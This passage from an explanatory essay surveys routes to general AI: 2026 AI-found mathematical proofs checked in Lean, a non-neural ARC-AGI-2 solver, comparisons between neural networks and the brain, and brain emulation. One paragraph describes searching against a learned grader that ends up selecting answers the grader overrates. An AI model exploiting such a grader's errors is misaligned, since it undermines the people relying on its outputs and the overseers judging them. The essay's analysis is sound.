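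A month later OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The company said almost all of them came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on around one in eleven.

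Most of the 372 results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples. The small share of counterexamples matters because searching for them is the part of mathematics most like brute force, since a program can sometimes just test one case after another. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

Later in October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture, from 1991, is that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the proof relied on a newly constructed auxiliary equation, and OpenAI had formalized the proof in Lean a day after the model found it. The system had to devise that equation itself,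 whereas a chess program only has to choose from a list of legal moves.

The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly the square root of x, or about 10⁸ for x = 10¹⁶. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude tried the problem in August and failed, though it improved a related bound. One of OpenAI's October results then gave an error of roughly x^(7/8), or 10¹⁴ in the same example. Leech and colleagues report that this result required something other than OpenAI's standard procedure.

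On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. The community checked the proof with several programs and also had to confirm that the statement in Alpöge's files was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean's shared library. A proof checker can't confirm this alone, because it will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Sutherland (2026) logged the checks on all 175,187 modules in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

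According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge collaborated with Claude, steering the work from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A person therefore made some of the choices between branches. How much explicit search Claude used is unknown, as is the number of failed attempts.

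AlphaProof's successors are easier to classify. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent by Tsoukalas and colleagues that searches with a checker in the loop. A language model proposes proof strategies, and Lean checks each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For the year's most famous results, the public record shows that a checker was used at the end but doesn't establish what process came before that.

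### AlexNot, a search without neural networks

All of these systems depend on a large neural network to decide what to try. In 2026 Case and Danger tested how far a program could get without one, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, works on ARC-AGI-2, a later edition of the visual puzzles that Ryan Greenblatt tried to solve with thousands of generated programs. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Most people can solve most of them, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

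AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. If every grid has been flipped upside down, for example, an instruction to flip it describes all the examples much more briefly than a list of coloured squares. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which keeps varying the best candidates so far, rather than trying programs in order of length. Coded pattern-matchers guide what it tries, using ideas that nearly all people share, such as counting, movement and whether two things are the same.

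It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger consider this comparable to the top three entries in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, although those entries were scored on a different, private set. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 had removed every puzzle that brute force could solve, so blind enumeration can't explain the score.

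AlexNot still fails 87% of puzzles that most people can do, so it is not close to general AI. Its guidance, like Deep Blue's evaluation function, is explicit code suited to one kind of problem. Case and Danger did adapt the approach to another task, recovering known differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements. They don't want the field to give up neural networks, and their best result, 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, came from combining AlexNot with the neural system that had won the year before.

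AlexNot shows that at least a few unfamiliar puzzles can be solved without a neural network, using only a good language for writing programs and a sensible way to search through them.

### Where there is nothing to check against

Puzzles like these allow only a partial check. More than one rule may fit the examples, so a program can reproduce all of them and still be wrong about the new grid. Lean, by contrast, checks every step of a proof. Most tasks have weaker checks than either, and how far the mathematical results will carry over to them depends on how much the weaker checks matter.

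In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that these methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. Many tasks can be tested this way. A program either passes its tests or doesn't, a chip design either meets its timing requirements or doesn't, and an AI researcher can measure whether a change to the training lowered the error.

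But there is no definite test for much of what people typically do with their minds, such as writing a eulogy that is right for the family, managing people fairly or giving a friend good advice. Shane Legg's minimal standard for general AI covers such tasks as much as it covers algebra. Developers can train a network to grade answers, using examples of what people approved of, and then search for answers that get high grades. The grader will make mistakes, though, and a search that picks the highest-graded of a million answers is quite likely to pick one that the grader has overrated. Past a certain point, more search mostly finds such overrated answers, whereas in chess or in Lean it can only help to find a better move or a valid proof.

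## What artificial neural networks take from the brain and what they leave out

The most successful searches outside games rely on a neural network to suggest what to try next. If those networks worked much as brains do, their success would support the view that general AI has to be brain-like. Despite their name, neuroscience supplied only some of the ideas behind them, mostly decades ago.

### Ideas from neuroscience

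The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the first artificial neurons in 1943. Each unit adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If a unit has two inputs that each count 1, a threshold of 2 makes it fire only when both are on, and a threshold of 1 makes it fire when either is. McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such units could carry out any logical function. The units model one fact about neurons, that a cell fires when it gets enough input, and leave out most others.

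These units could not learn. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, which adjusts its weights after each mistake. If it should have fired and didn't, it raises the weights of the inputs that were on. If it fired wrongly, it lowers them. The rule trains only one layer of weights, and one layer can't even learn to fire when exactly one of two inputs is on.

Convolutional networks take more from the brain. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, and others responded to such an edge anywhere in a small area. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modeled on these two kinds of cell. Later networks based on it use one set of weights to detect the same small pattern at every position in an image.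 AlphaZero used a network of this type. The brain has no known way of sharing weights like that, because every synapse (a connection between two neurons) has its own strength.

A program that uses experience replay stores past experiences and keeps training on random samples of them, which helps to stop new lessons from overwriting old ones. DeepMind used the method in a program that learned to play Atari video games, and called it biologically inspired because rats' brains replay recent experiences during sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had proposed it for reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored did so again while it slept. The biology probably did more to encourage people to use the method than to inspire it.

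In learning from reward, the influence ran both ways. Psychologists had proposed by the early 1970s that animals learn most when a reward surprises them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this into a method for computers, which calculates a reward prediction error at every step:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the program's estimate of future reward from a situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If a monkey has learned that a light means juice worth 1, then, ignoring γ, an unexpected light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the monkey expected it. If no juice comes, the error is −1.

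Wolfram Schultz had recorded monkey neurons that release the chemical dopamine, and they behaved this way. They fired in a burst at the light, kept their usual rate when the expected juice arrived and paused when it didn't. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used the computer method to explain the recordings. In 2020 researchers at DeepMind and Harvard drew on a newer AI algorithm that learns a range of predictions, some optimistic and some pessimistic. They found that dopamine neurons in mice vary in a similar way.

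### Ideas from elsewhere

Neuroscience contributed much less to what distinguishes a language model. As Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, nobody designed these models to resemble the brain.

Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, and a main attraction was that it could process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits modern chips. Its central calculation, called attention, only loosely resembles human attention. A listener remembers only the last few words and the gist, while a transformer can use the numbers it has computed and stored for every earlier word in its input, which may run to hundreds of thousands of words.

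Training on text has roots in information theory. In 1951 Claude Shannon, who had written about chess programs the year before, measured how predictable English is by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage.

Backpropagation, the method that adjusts the weights, is an application of calculus. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986. Rumelhart and Hinton had trained as psychologists, but all three wrote that the procedure, in its form at the time, was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

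### Why backpropagation seems implausible in a brain

Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error. In a very small network, an input x is multiplied by a weight a to give a hidden value h, and h is multiplied by a weight b to give the output. If x = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 2, then h is 0.5 and the output is 1. Suppose the output should have been 0, so the error is 1. The contributions are

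for b: error × h = 0.5

for a: error × b × x = 2

Subtracting a tenth of each leaves b at 1.95 and a at 0.3, and the output falls from 1 to 0.585.

The second line is the problem, because the correct change to a depends on b, the weight of a connection further along. In a network with 100 layers, the change to an early weight depends on the weights in every later layer.

In 2019 Whittington and Bogacz set out three objections to the idea that the brain learns by backpropagation, in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*. First, synapses change in response to local signals, such as the activity of the two neurons they join, and those signals don't obviously include an error from many layers away. Second, backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Pairs of neurons in the cortex connect in both directions more often than by chance,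 but not always, and no obvious mechanism would keep the two strengths equal. Third, backpropagation requires calculating how much a slight change in a unit's input would change its output, but real neurons send spikes, and a neuron either fires or doesn't. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) adds that backpropagation separates learning from use, which a brain is unlikely to do.

A network can learn without matching weights. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent the error back through random weights. If the return weight in the small network above is 0.7 instead of 2, a falls only to 0.43, but the output still improves, to about 0.84. A return weight with the wrong sign would at first push a the wrong way. During training, though, the forward weights tend to come to roughly agree with the random ones,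 and the errors sent back become useful.

Other proposals describe how the brain could supply the missing local error. In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues suggested that feedback connections alter neurons' activity, and that the resulting differences guide changes in nearby synapses. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a network that computes errors in model dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Each error is the difference between excitation from higher areas and inhibition from neighbouring cells. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes that separate error neurons compute the errors, and cites signs of such error signals in humans, monkeys, mice and birds.

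*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the brain may learn by a different principle from backpropagation. The network first settles into the activity it should have had, and then the weights change to make that activity more likely. The paper illustrates the difference with a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. An injured ear then stops it from hearing the water. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect less of a salmon smell next time. If the activity settles first, the network can compensate, and the bear can still expect to smell salmon.

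An experiment on mice suggests that neurons receive individual teaching signals, which backpropagation would require. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (2025), Francioni, Tang and colleagues rewarded mice for controlling two groups of four or five neurons each. Because the experimenters had decided what each neuron did in the task, they knew which ones ought to become more active. Signals in the dendrites differed in sign according to the neuron's role, and disrupting them impaired learning. Most alternatives to backpropagation would also require individual teaching signals, so the experiment can't show which method the brain uses.

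No alternative has displaced backpropagation in engineering. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of the alternatives, finds that none yet matches backpropagation's combination of scale, generality and suitability for existing hardware. Even if the brain turns out to do something similar, people chose backpropagation for today's language models because it worked on computers.

### Data, energy and learning after training

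The table lists the main differences between a brain and a language model. The model figures describe the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, because the leading companies seldom publish figures for their models.

| | Human brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Spikes lasting about a millisecond | Numbers, recalculated for every word |
| Feedback | Many connections from later areas back to earlier ones | None within a single pass through the layers |
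| Learning | Synapses respond to local signals | Backpropagation computes every change from an overall error |
| Words encountered | Roughly 100 million by the early teens | About 15 trillion tokens |
| Energy | About 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years | About 21,600 megawatt-hours for training |
| After training | Synapses keep changing | Weights normally stay fixed |

A language model has one kind of feedback, since it reads each word it has written before choosing the next. Written reasoning uses this loop heavily, but the loop can carry only words.

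Even allowing for tokens often being only part of a word, Llama read roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because a child also learns from seeing and handling things, starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and doesn't have to learn dozens of languages and the contents of a library. Still, people plainly learn language from far fewer words. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) says that language models have overturned claims that certain features of grammar can't be learned from text alone, but suggests that training on more realistic kinds and amounts of data would allow more general tests.

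A brain runs on about 20 watts. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of training on chips that draw up to 700 watts each. At full power, that training would use about 6,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in 20 years, not counting cooling. The gap is much smaller once training is over. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds, though requests that involve long reasoning use far more.

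A trained model can use the information in its input text, so it can follow the rules of a game it has just read about. It loses that information when the text is removed, unless the system has saved notes to read later. Developers can train the weights further, but new training tends to damage old abilities unless they mix in old material, as experience replay does. A person can learn a colleague's name on Monday and remember it on Tuesday, without forgetting everyone else's, and needs none of these measures to do so.

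### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Despite these differences, the numbers inside a language model can help predict human brain activity. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Volunteers read or listen to text while researchers record their brain activity. The researchers then run the same text through the model and save the numbers it computes. For each recording site in the brain, they fit a weighted sum of those numbers to predict the activity there, with a penalty on large weights. They then test the weighted sum on text they left out of the fitting, and calculate the correlation r between predicted and actual activity.

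Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because recordings are noisy. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the highest correlation possible when researchers average n recordings of the same text:

ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n))

S is the variation in activity that the text causes, and N is the variation from noise. If the two are equal, the ceiling is 0.71 for one recording and 0.89 for an average of four. Researchers usually divide r by the ceiling. With r = 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.71, a model scores 0.57. Squaring that score gives the share of explainable variance the model accounts for, which is 32%. Maier and colleagues found that the common methods underestimate the ceiling in some settings, which makes models look better than they are.

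In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of recordings of brain activity. On one set, GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, accounted for 100% of the explainable variance. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, and the researchers took this as evidence that the brain understands language partly by predicting it.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same recordings and found that much of this depended on how the earlier team had divided the data. Sentences from a single passage could appear in both the fitting data and the test data. Brain activity at neighbouring moments is similar for reasons unrelated to the text, so a formula can score well just by treating neighbouring sentences alike. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that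 did only this and used no information about language, and it matched or beat GPT-2 XL. When they tested on whole passages left out of the fitting, the simple model's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed above zero.

In all three sets, simple features accounted for over 80% of the remaining variance that GPT-2 XL predicted. These features were the position of the words, the rate at which they arrived and a fixed list of numbers for each word. The list for "bank" is the same whether the word means a riverbank or a financial institution, so these scores owed little to the model's handling of context. The link with next-word prediction also disappeared when models that ignore context were excluded.

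This seriously undermines the 2021 claims, but not the whole field. The three sets had ten, five and five participants, and most studies of other recordings had divided their data properly. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that larger studies, with longer stories, often find that models that predict words better also predict brain activity better.

### Bigger models, and the order of processing

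If language models became general by becoming more like brains, larger, more capable ones should predict brain activity better. At first they did. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) reports that performance at predicting brain activity rose by about 15% between models with 125 million weights and models with 30 billion.

Newer studies mostly find that the gains stop early. Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, used brain recordings of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion weights did about as well as those with up to 14 billion, while models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports no systematic gain across six models with about 7 to 14 billion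 weights. AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked models during training and found that the match with the brain peaked after about 8 billion of 300 billion tokens. The models' knowledge of grammar also levelled off early, but their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving.

So these models gained many of the abilities that matter for general AI without becoming more similar to the brain's language areas. But the models tested are tiny compared with the leading ones of 2026. People also do much of their reasoning in other brain areas, and comparing the models with those areas might give a different result.

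Two systems can arrive at similar information by different routes, so a correlation at one layer is also weak evidence that they use the same method. Raugel and colleagues therefore looked at the order in which the information appears. Three people listened to ten hours of audiobooks while a scanner measured the magnetic fields from their brains many times a second. Early layers of a language model best matched activity soon after a word began, and later layers matched later activity. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. Among eight models that differed only in size, this correlation rose from an unreliable 0.44 in the smallest to 0.96 in the largest, with smaller gains as the models grew.

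*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found no such progression across the brain in recordings of 112 people hearing *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Most brain regions matched early and late layers about equally well, and a fixed list of numbers for each word often did nearly as well as the full model.

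The two results may be compatible. Yang and colleagues' scanner took one image every two seconds, too slow to follow the processing of a single word. Their main model was also given only one sentence at a time and could read ahead within it. Raugel and colleagues gave their models 50 words of context, and found that the order matched much less well in models that read ahead. But even if the order is the same, that may be because anything that understands speech has to identify words before it can combine their meanings. The match also appeared in networks that aren't transformers, so it doesn't depend on one design.

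*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes an explanation some researchers favour, that brains and models learn similar general-purpose information because they learn from similar material. AlphaZero probably developed human-like chess concepts for a similar reason. In vision, networks may resemble the brain without any learning. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that convolutional networks with random weights resembled the first stage of the visual cortex more closely than trained ones did.

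Some of the information that predicts brain activity still seems to be useful for handling language, whatever method produces it. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes an experiment that trained models to predict brain activity badly while trying to preserve their ability to predict text. These models did worse on language tests than comparison models that had kept their match with brain activity.

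### Where a language model is brain-like

A present-day language model resembles the brain to different degrees at the three levels, and least in its wiring. It keeps the weighted sums and layers that go back to McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt, but it has no spikes and no separate physical connection for each weight.

A language model learns by a method that nobody has yet found in a brain. It may process sentences more as we do, since models and brains both build up information about meaning, perhaps in a similar order, but nobody has shown that they use the same steps.

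The likeness is strongest in behaviour, since a model can hold a conversation about almost anything. But even this likeness can weaken as models improve. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared how badly models predicted each word of a story with how long 180 people took to read that word. Early in training, people tended to take longer over the words that models predicted badly. The correlation then declined as the models became better than people at predicting the next word.

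## Emulating a brain or rebuilding its learning methods

Ordinary neural networks borrow only a few ideas from the brain. Two other approaches take much more from it. Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain into a computer, cell by cell and connection by connection. That requires an enormous amount of detail, but nobody has to understand how the brain as a whole thinks. The second approach would work out how the brain learns and write those methods as ordinary software, which requires understanding the methods but leaves out most of the detail.

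### From a brain to a program

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University set out the steps of emulation in a roadmap in 2008. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the progress since then. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Preserve. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals so that its structure doesn't decay.
2. Scan. A machine cuts the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one.
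3. Trace the wiring. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
4. Assign cell behaviour. Researchers decide how each simulated neuron responds to its inputs and how strong each synapse is. The images show little of this, so it has to come mostly from recordings of living brains.
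5. Simulate. A computer runs all the neurons together, ideally with a body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces the brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. A model that just matches the behaviour is a simulation. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

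Sandberg and Bostrom did not know how much biological detail an emulation would need, and this is still unknown. They estimated that a human brain made of simple spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that modelling the electrical behaviour of each part of a cell would take about 10²². The fastest supercomputer passed the lower figure in 2022, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the newer report, ranks the lack of good experimental data first among the obstacles. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain.

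### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map showing individual synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans* | about 300 | The whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | about 166,000 | The brain and nerve cord, with 125 million synapses |
| Mouse | about 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | about 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses |

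The fly figures are for a male. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls the map of his brain the largest brain map to date by number of neurons. A human brain has about 520,000 times as many neurons as that fly. It also has about 800,000 times as many synapses, based on the lowest common estimate of 100 trillion for a human brain. The human sample in the table is less than a millionth of a brain, and its makers had fully checked only 104 of its cells when they released it.

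Checking is the most expensive part of mapping a brain. The male fly connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the result another $7–21 billion.

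The cost of mapping neurons is falling quickly as software makes fewer mistakes. It was about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron, or $86 billion at $1, a price the summary projects for around 2030. The real cost would probably be higher because human neurons are much larger and more tangled than a fish's.

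### What the fly's wiring predicts

The best evidence that a connectome is useful comes from a fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. It has more than 127,000 neurons, all with identical properties. Each one adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. When a neuron fires, its effect on another is

effect = s × n × w

Here n is the number of synapses from the first neuron to the second, and s is +1 if those synapses are excitatory or −1 if they are inhibitory. The constant w is the same for every synapse in the brain. If w were 0.3 millivolts and the second neuron fired at 7 millivolts above rest, one spike through 20 excitatory synapses would bring it close to firing, and another soon afterwards would make it fire.

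The connectome supplies n, and other software had predicted s from the appearance of the synapses. Only w was left to fit, and the researchers chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model got 91% of 164 predictions right, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae.

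That is a remarkable result for a model with one adjustable number. But the simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and the simulated fly never gets hungry or learns. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* notes that most published models of this kind have predicted simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, joined this model to a simulated fly body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. In its video the fly walks to food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two of these control steering and another sets the walking speed, while separate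 controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The simulated visual system had almost no influence on what the fly did.

Bing Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues responded by connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body. The combined model learned to walk through reinforcement learning. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other researchers who suspect that a randomly wired network could also learn to walk. Shiu partly agreed, and said that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

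A realistic walk is therefore poor evidence that the brain model behind it is right, since the trained parts can produce most of the movement. The same goes for the videos that followed the release of the male fly map, in which its connectome seemed to play computer games. Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demos whose code he could examine had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one song and barely used its eyes. The new map could support better experiments, though, because it includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body.

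### Why the worm's wiring is not enough

Biologists published the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has simulated basic crawling, but the real worm also follows smells, seeks a preferred temperature, sleeps and learns which odours indicate food. The lack of a good simulation decades after 1986 suggests that a wiring diagram alone does not determine behaviour.

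A wiring diagram, or connectome, leaves out how strong each connection is, and often whether it excites or inhibits. For example, a neuron might make a worm back away when its total input is positive. It has ten synapses from a touch sensor, which excite it, and five from a food sensor, which inhibit it. If every synapse has a strength of 1, touching the worm near food gives a total of 10 − 5 = 5, and it retreats. A worm with the same connectome but food synapses three times as strong would stay, because its total would be 10 − 15 = −5.

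Many of the worm's signals also travel outside its synaptic wiring. Its neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can drift to cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor that responds to it. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons with light and watched how others reacted, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently than expected from the anatomy, partly because of neuropeptides.

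The wiring also varies, and as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Since such worms behave much alike, some of the detail that a scan records may not matter, but nobody knows yet which detail that is.

Researchers can fill the gaps by fitting a model to recorded activity. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm simulates 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards food as a real worm does. Its builders adjusted the synapses until the simulated activity resembled recordings, so the model's synapses may still differ from the worm's. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

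Flies may be easier to emulate than worms or people. Mineault points out that fly brains differ little between individuals and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas in the mammalian cortex a great deal depends on learning. People probably store what they learn largely in the strengths of their synapses, so emulating a human brain would require the information that current maps record worst.

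### The largest simulations

Some simulations are already far bigger than any connectome. The Allen Institute (2025) describes a simulated mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. *CerebroSim* (2026) is a whole-brain simulator that works at a scale of 100 trillion synapses, the low end of estimates for a human brain.

Builders of these large simulations have to estimate most of the connections, so the results aren't copies of a real brain. The largest map of mouse cortex contains 523 million synapses, so at most 2% of the synapses in the Fugaku simulation could match ones that anyone has traced. For a human brain, the share is practically zero. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, placed simulated rat neurons at realistic densities, connected them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the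 totals matched measurements. Its latest large model has 4.2 million neurons, and their overall activity resembles a rat's. But many combinations of settings can produce similar overall activity, so the resemblance doesn't show that the details are right.

A Stanford project aims to model the human brain by recording volunteers' brain activity with scanners while they watch, remember and describe scenes, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026). The scanners can't distinguish single neurons, so the resulting model would be a simulation, not an emulation, though it may predict brain activity well.

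By late 2026 nobody had reproduced the full behaviour of even a worm. According to the summary of the 2025 report, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars each. An emulated fly would be a scientific triumph but not general AI. The same summary suggests that emulating a human brain would take about a decade or more and at least $10 billion, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* estimates a few decades. AI could speed this up by taking over the tracing and checking, but it can't supply measurements that nobody has made. An AI that could plan and run the missing neuroscience would already be close to general AI, so emulation is very unlikely to produce the first general AI.

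### Byrnes's shortcut

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that the brain's workings may be hopelessly complicated, but thinks this matters much less than it seems. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), he distinguishes what a circuit does from how it does it.

One of his examples is an electronic circuit from 1996 that Adrian Thompson designed using simulated evolution. The circuit could tell two tones apart with only 37 logic gates, but it used its components in bizarre ways and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Explaining exactly how it works would be very difficult, but any programmer can write code that does the same task.

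Byrnes thinks the brain is full of such circuits. Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the rhythm of the stomach. Biologists have mapped all its wiring and studied it for decades, but they still can't fully explain it. Byrnes writes that if a general AI needed a rhythm, he could produce one with a single line of code. He argues that people can work out what any useful brain circuit does and write a program that does the same.

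He is most confident of this for the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He sees it as a fairly uniform learning machine that models the world and uses the model to choose actions that bring reward. Anything it does well must help with that job, so there should be an explanation that people can follow. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which he regards as the source of innate reactions. If an instinct helped our ancestors in 500 situations and hurt them in 499, evolution would keep it, and there would be no tidy explanation for it.

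Byrnes later developed this into a division between a learning subsystem, which contains almost no knowledge at birth and takes up over 90% of the brain's volume, and a much smaller steering subsystem. When a child notices a biscuit tin, the learning subsystem produces the thought of opening it and predicts what would happen. The steering subsystem has no built-in concept of a tin, but it innately responds to sugar as a reward. After a few biscuits, the learning subsystem has learned to predict that response, so the thought of the tin is attractive before the child tastes any sugar. If a thought's predicted result is poor, another thought replaces it. The child learns from the gap between expected and actual reward, much as the dopamine recordings suggest.

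On this account, a programmer needs to rebuild the learning subsystem but can give it a simpler set of innate drives. Byrnes doesn't think general AI requires our social instincts, though he thinks understanding them would help a great deal in making it safe.

### How good is the argument?

Byrnes concludes that the main principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm. A reader objected that he uses "key operating principles" to mean algorithms when he talks about people and molecular machinery when he talks about worms. Byrnes explains that he is comparing specific human abilities, such as conversation and invention, with everything a worm's nervous system does to help it survive and reproduce. That makes the claim more plausible and less surprising. If the comparison also covered only specific worm abilities, such as crawling and following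 smells, the worm would surely be easier to understand.

The lobster's stomach rhythm is also a convenient example, because people knew how to program a rhythm before they studied lobsters. Nobody knows how to write a program that learns language from as few words as a child hears. We can describe that task in a sentence, but the description doesn't help us write the program.

Learning and steering may also be hard to separate. Byrnes himself says that signals from outside the cortex direct a baby's attention to human speech. If learning depends on many such hints, a programmer who leaves out the instincts may build a system that learns much less than a child does. Byrnes may be right that a few simple hints would be enough, but only a working system could show that.

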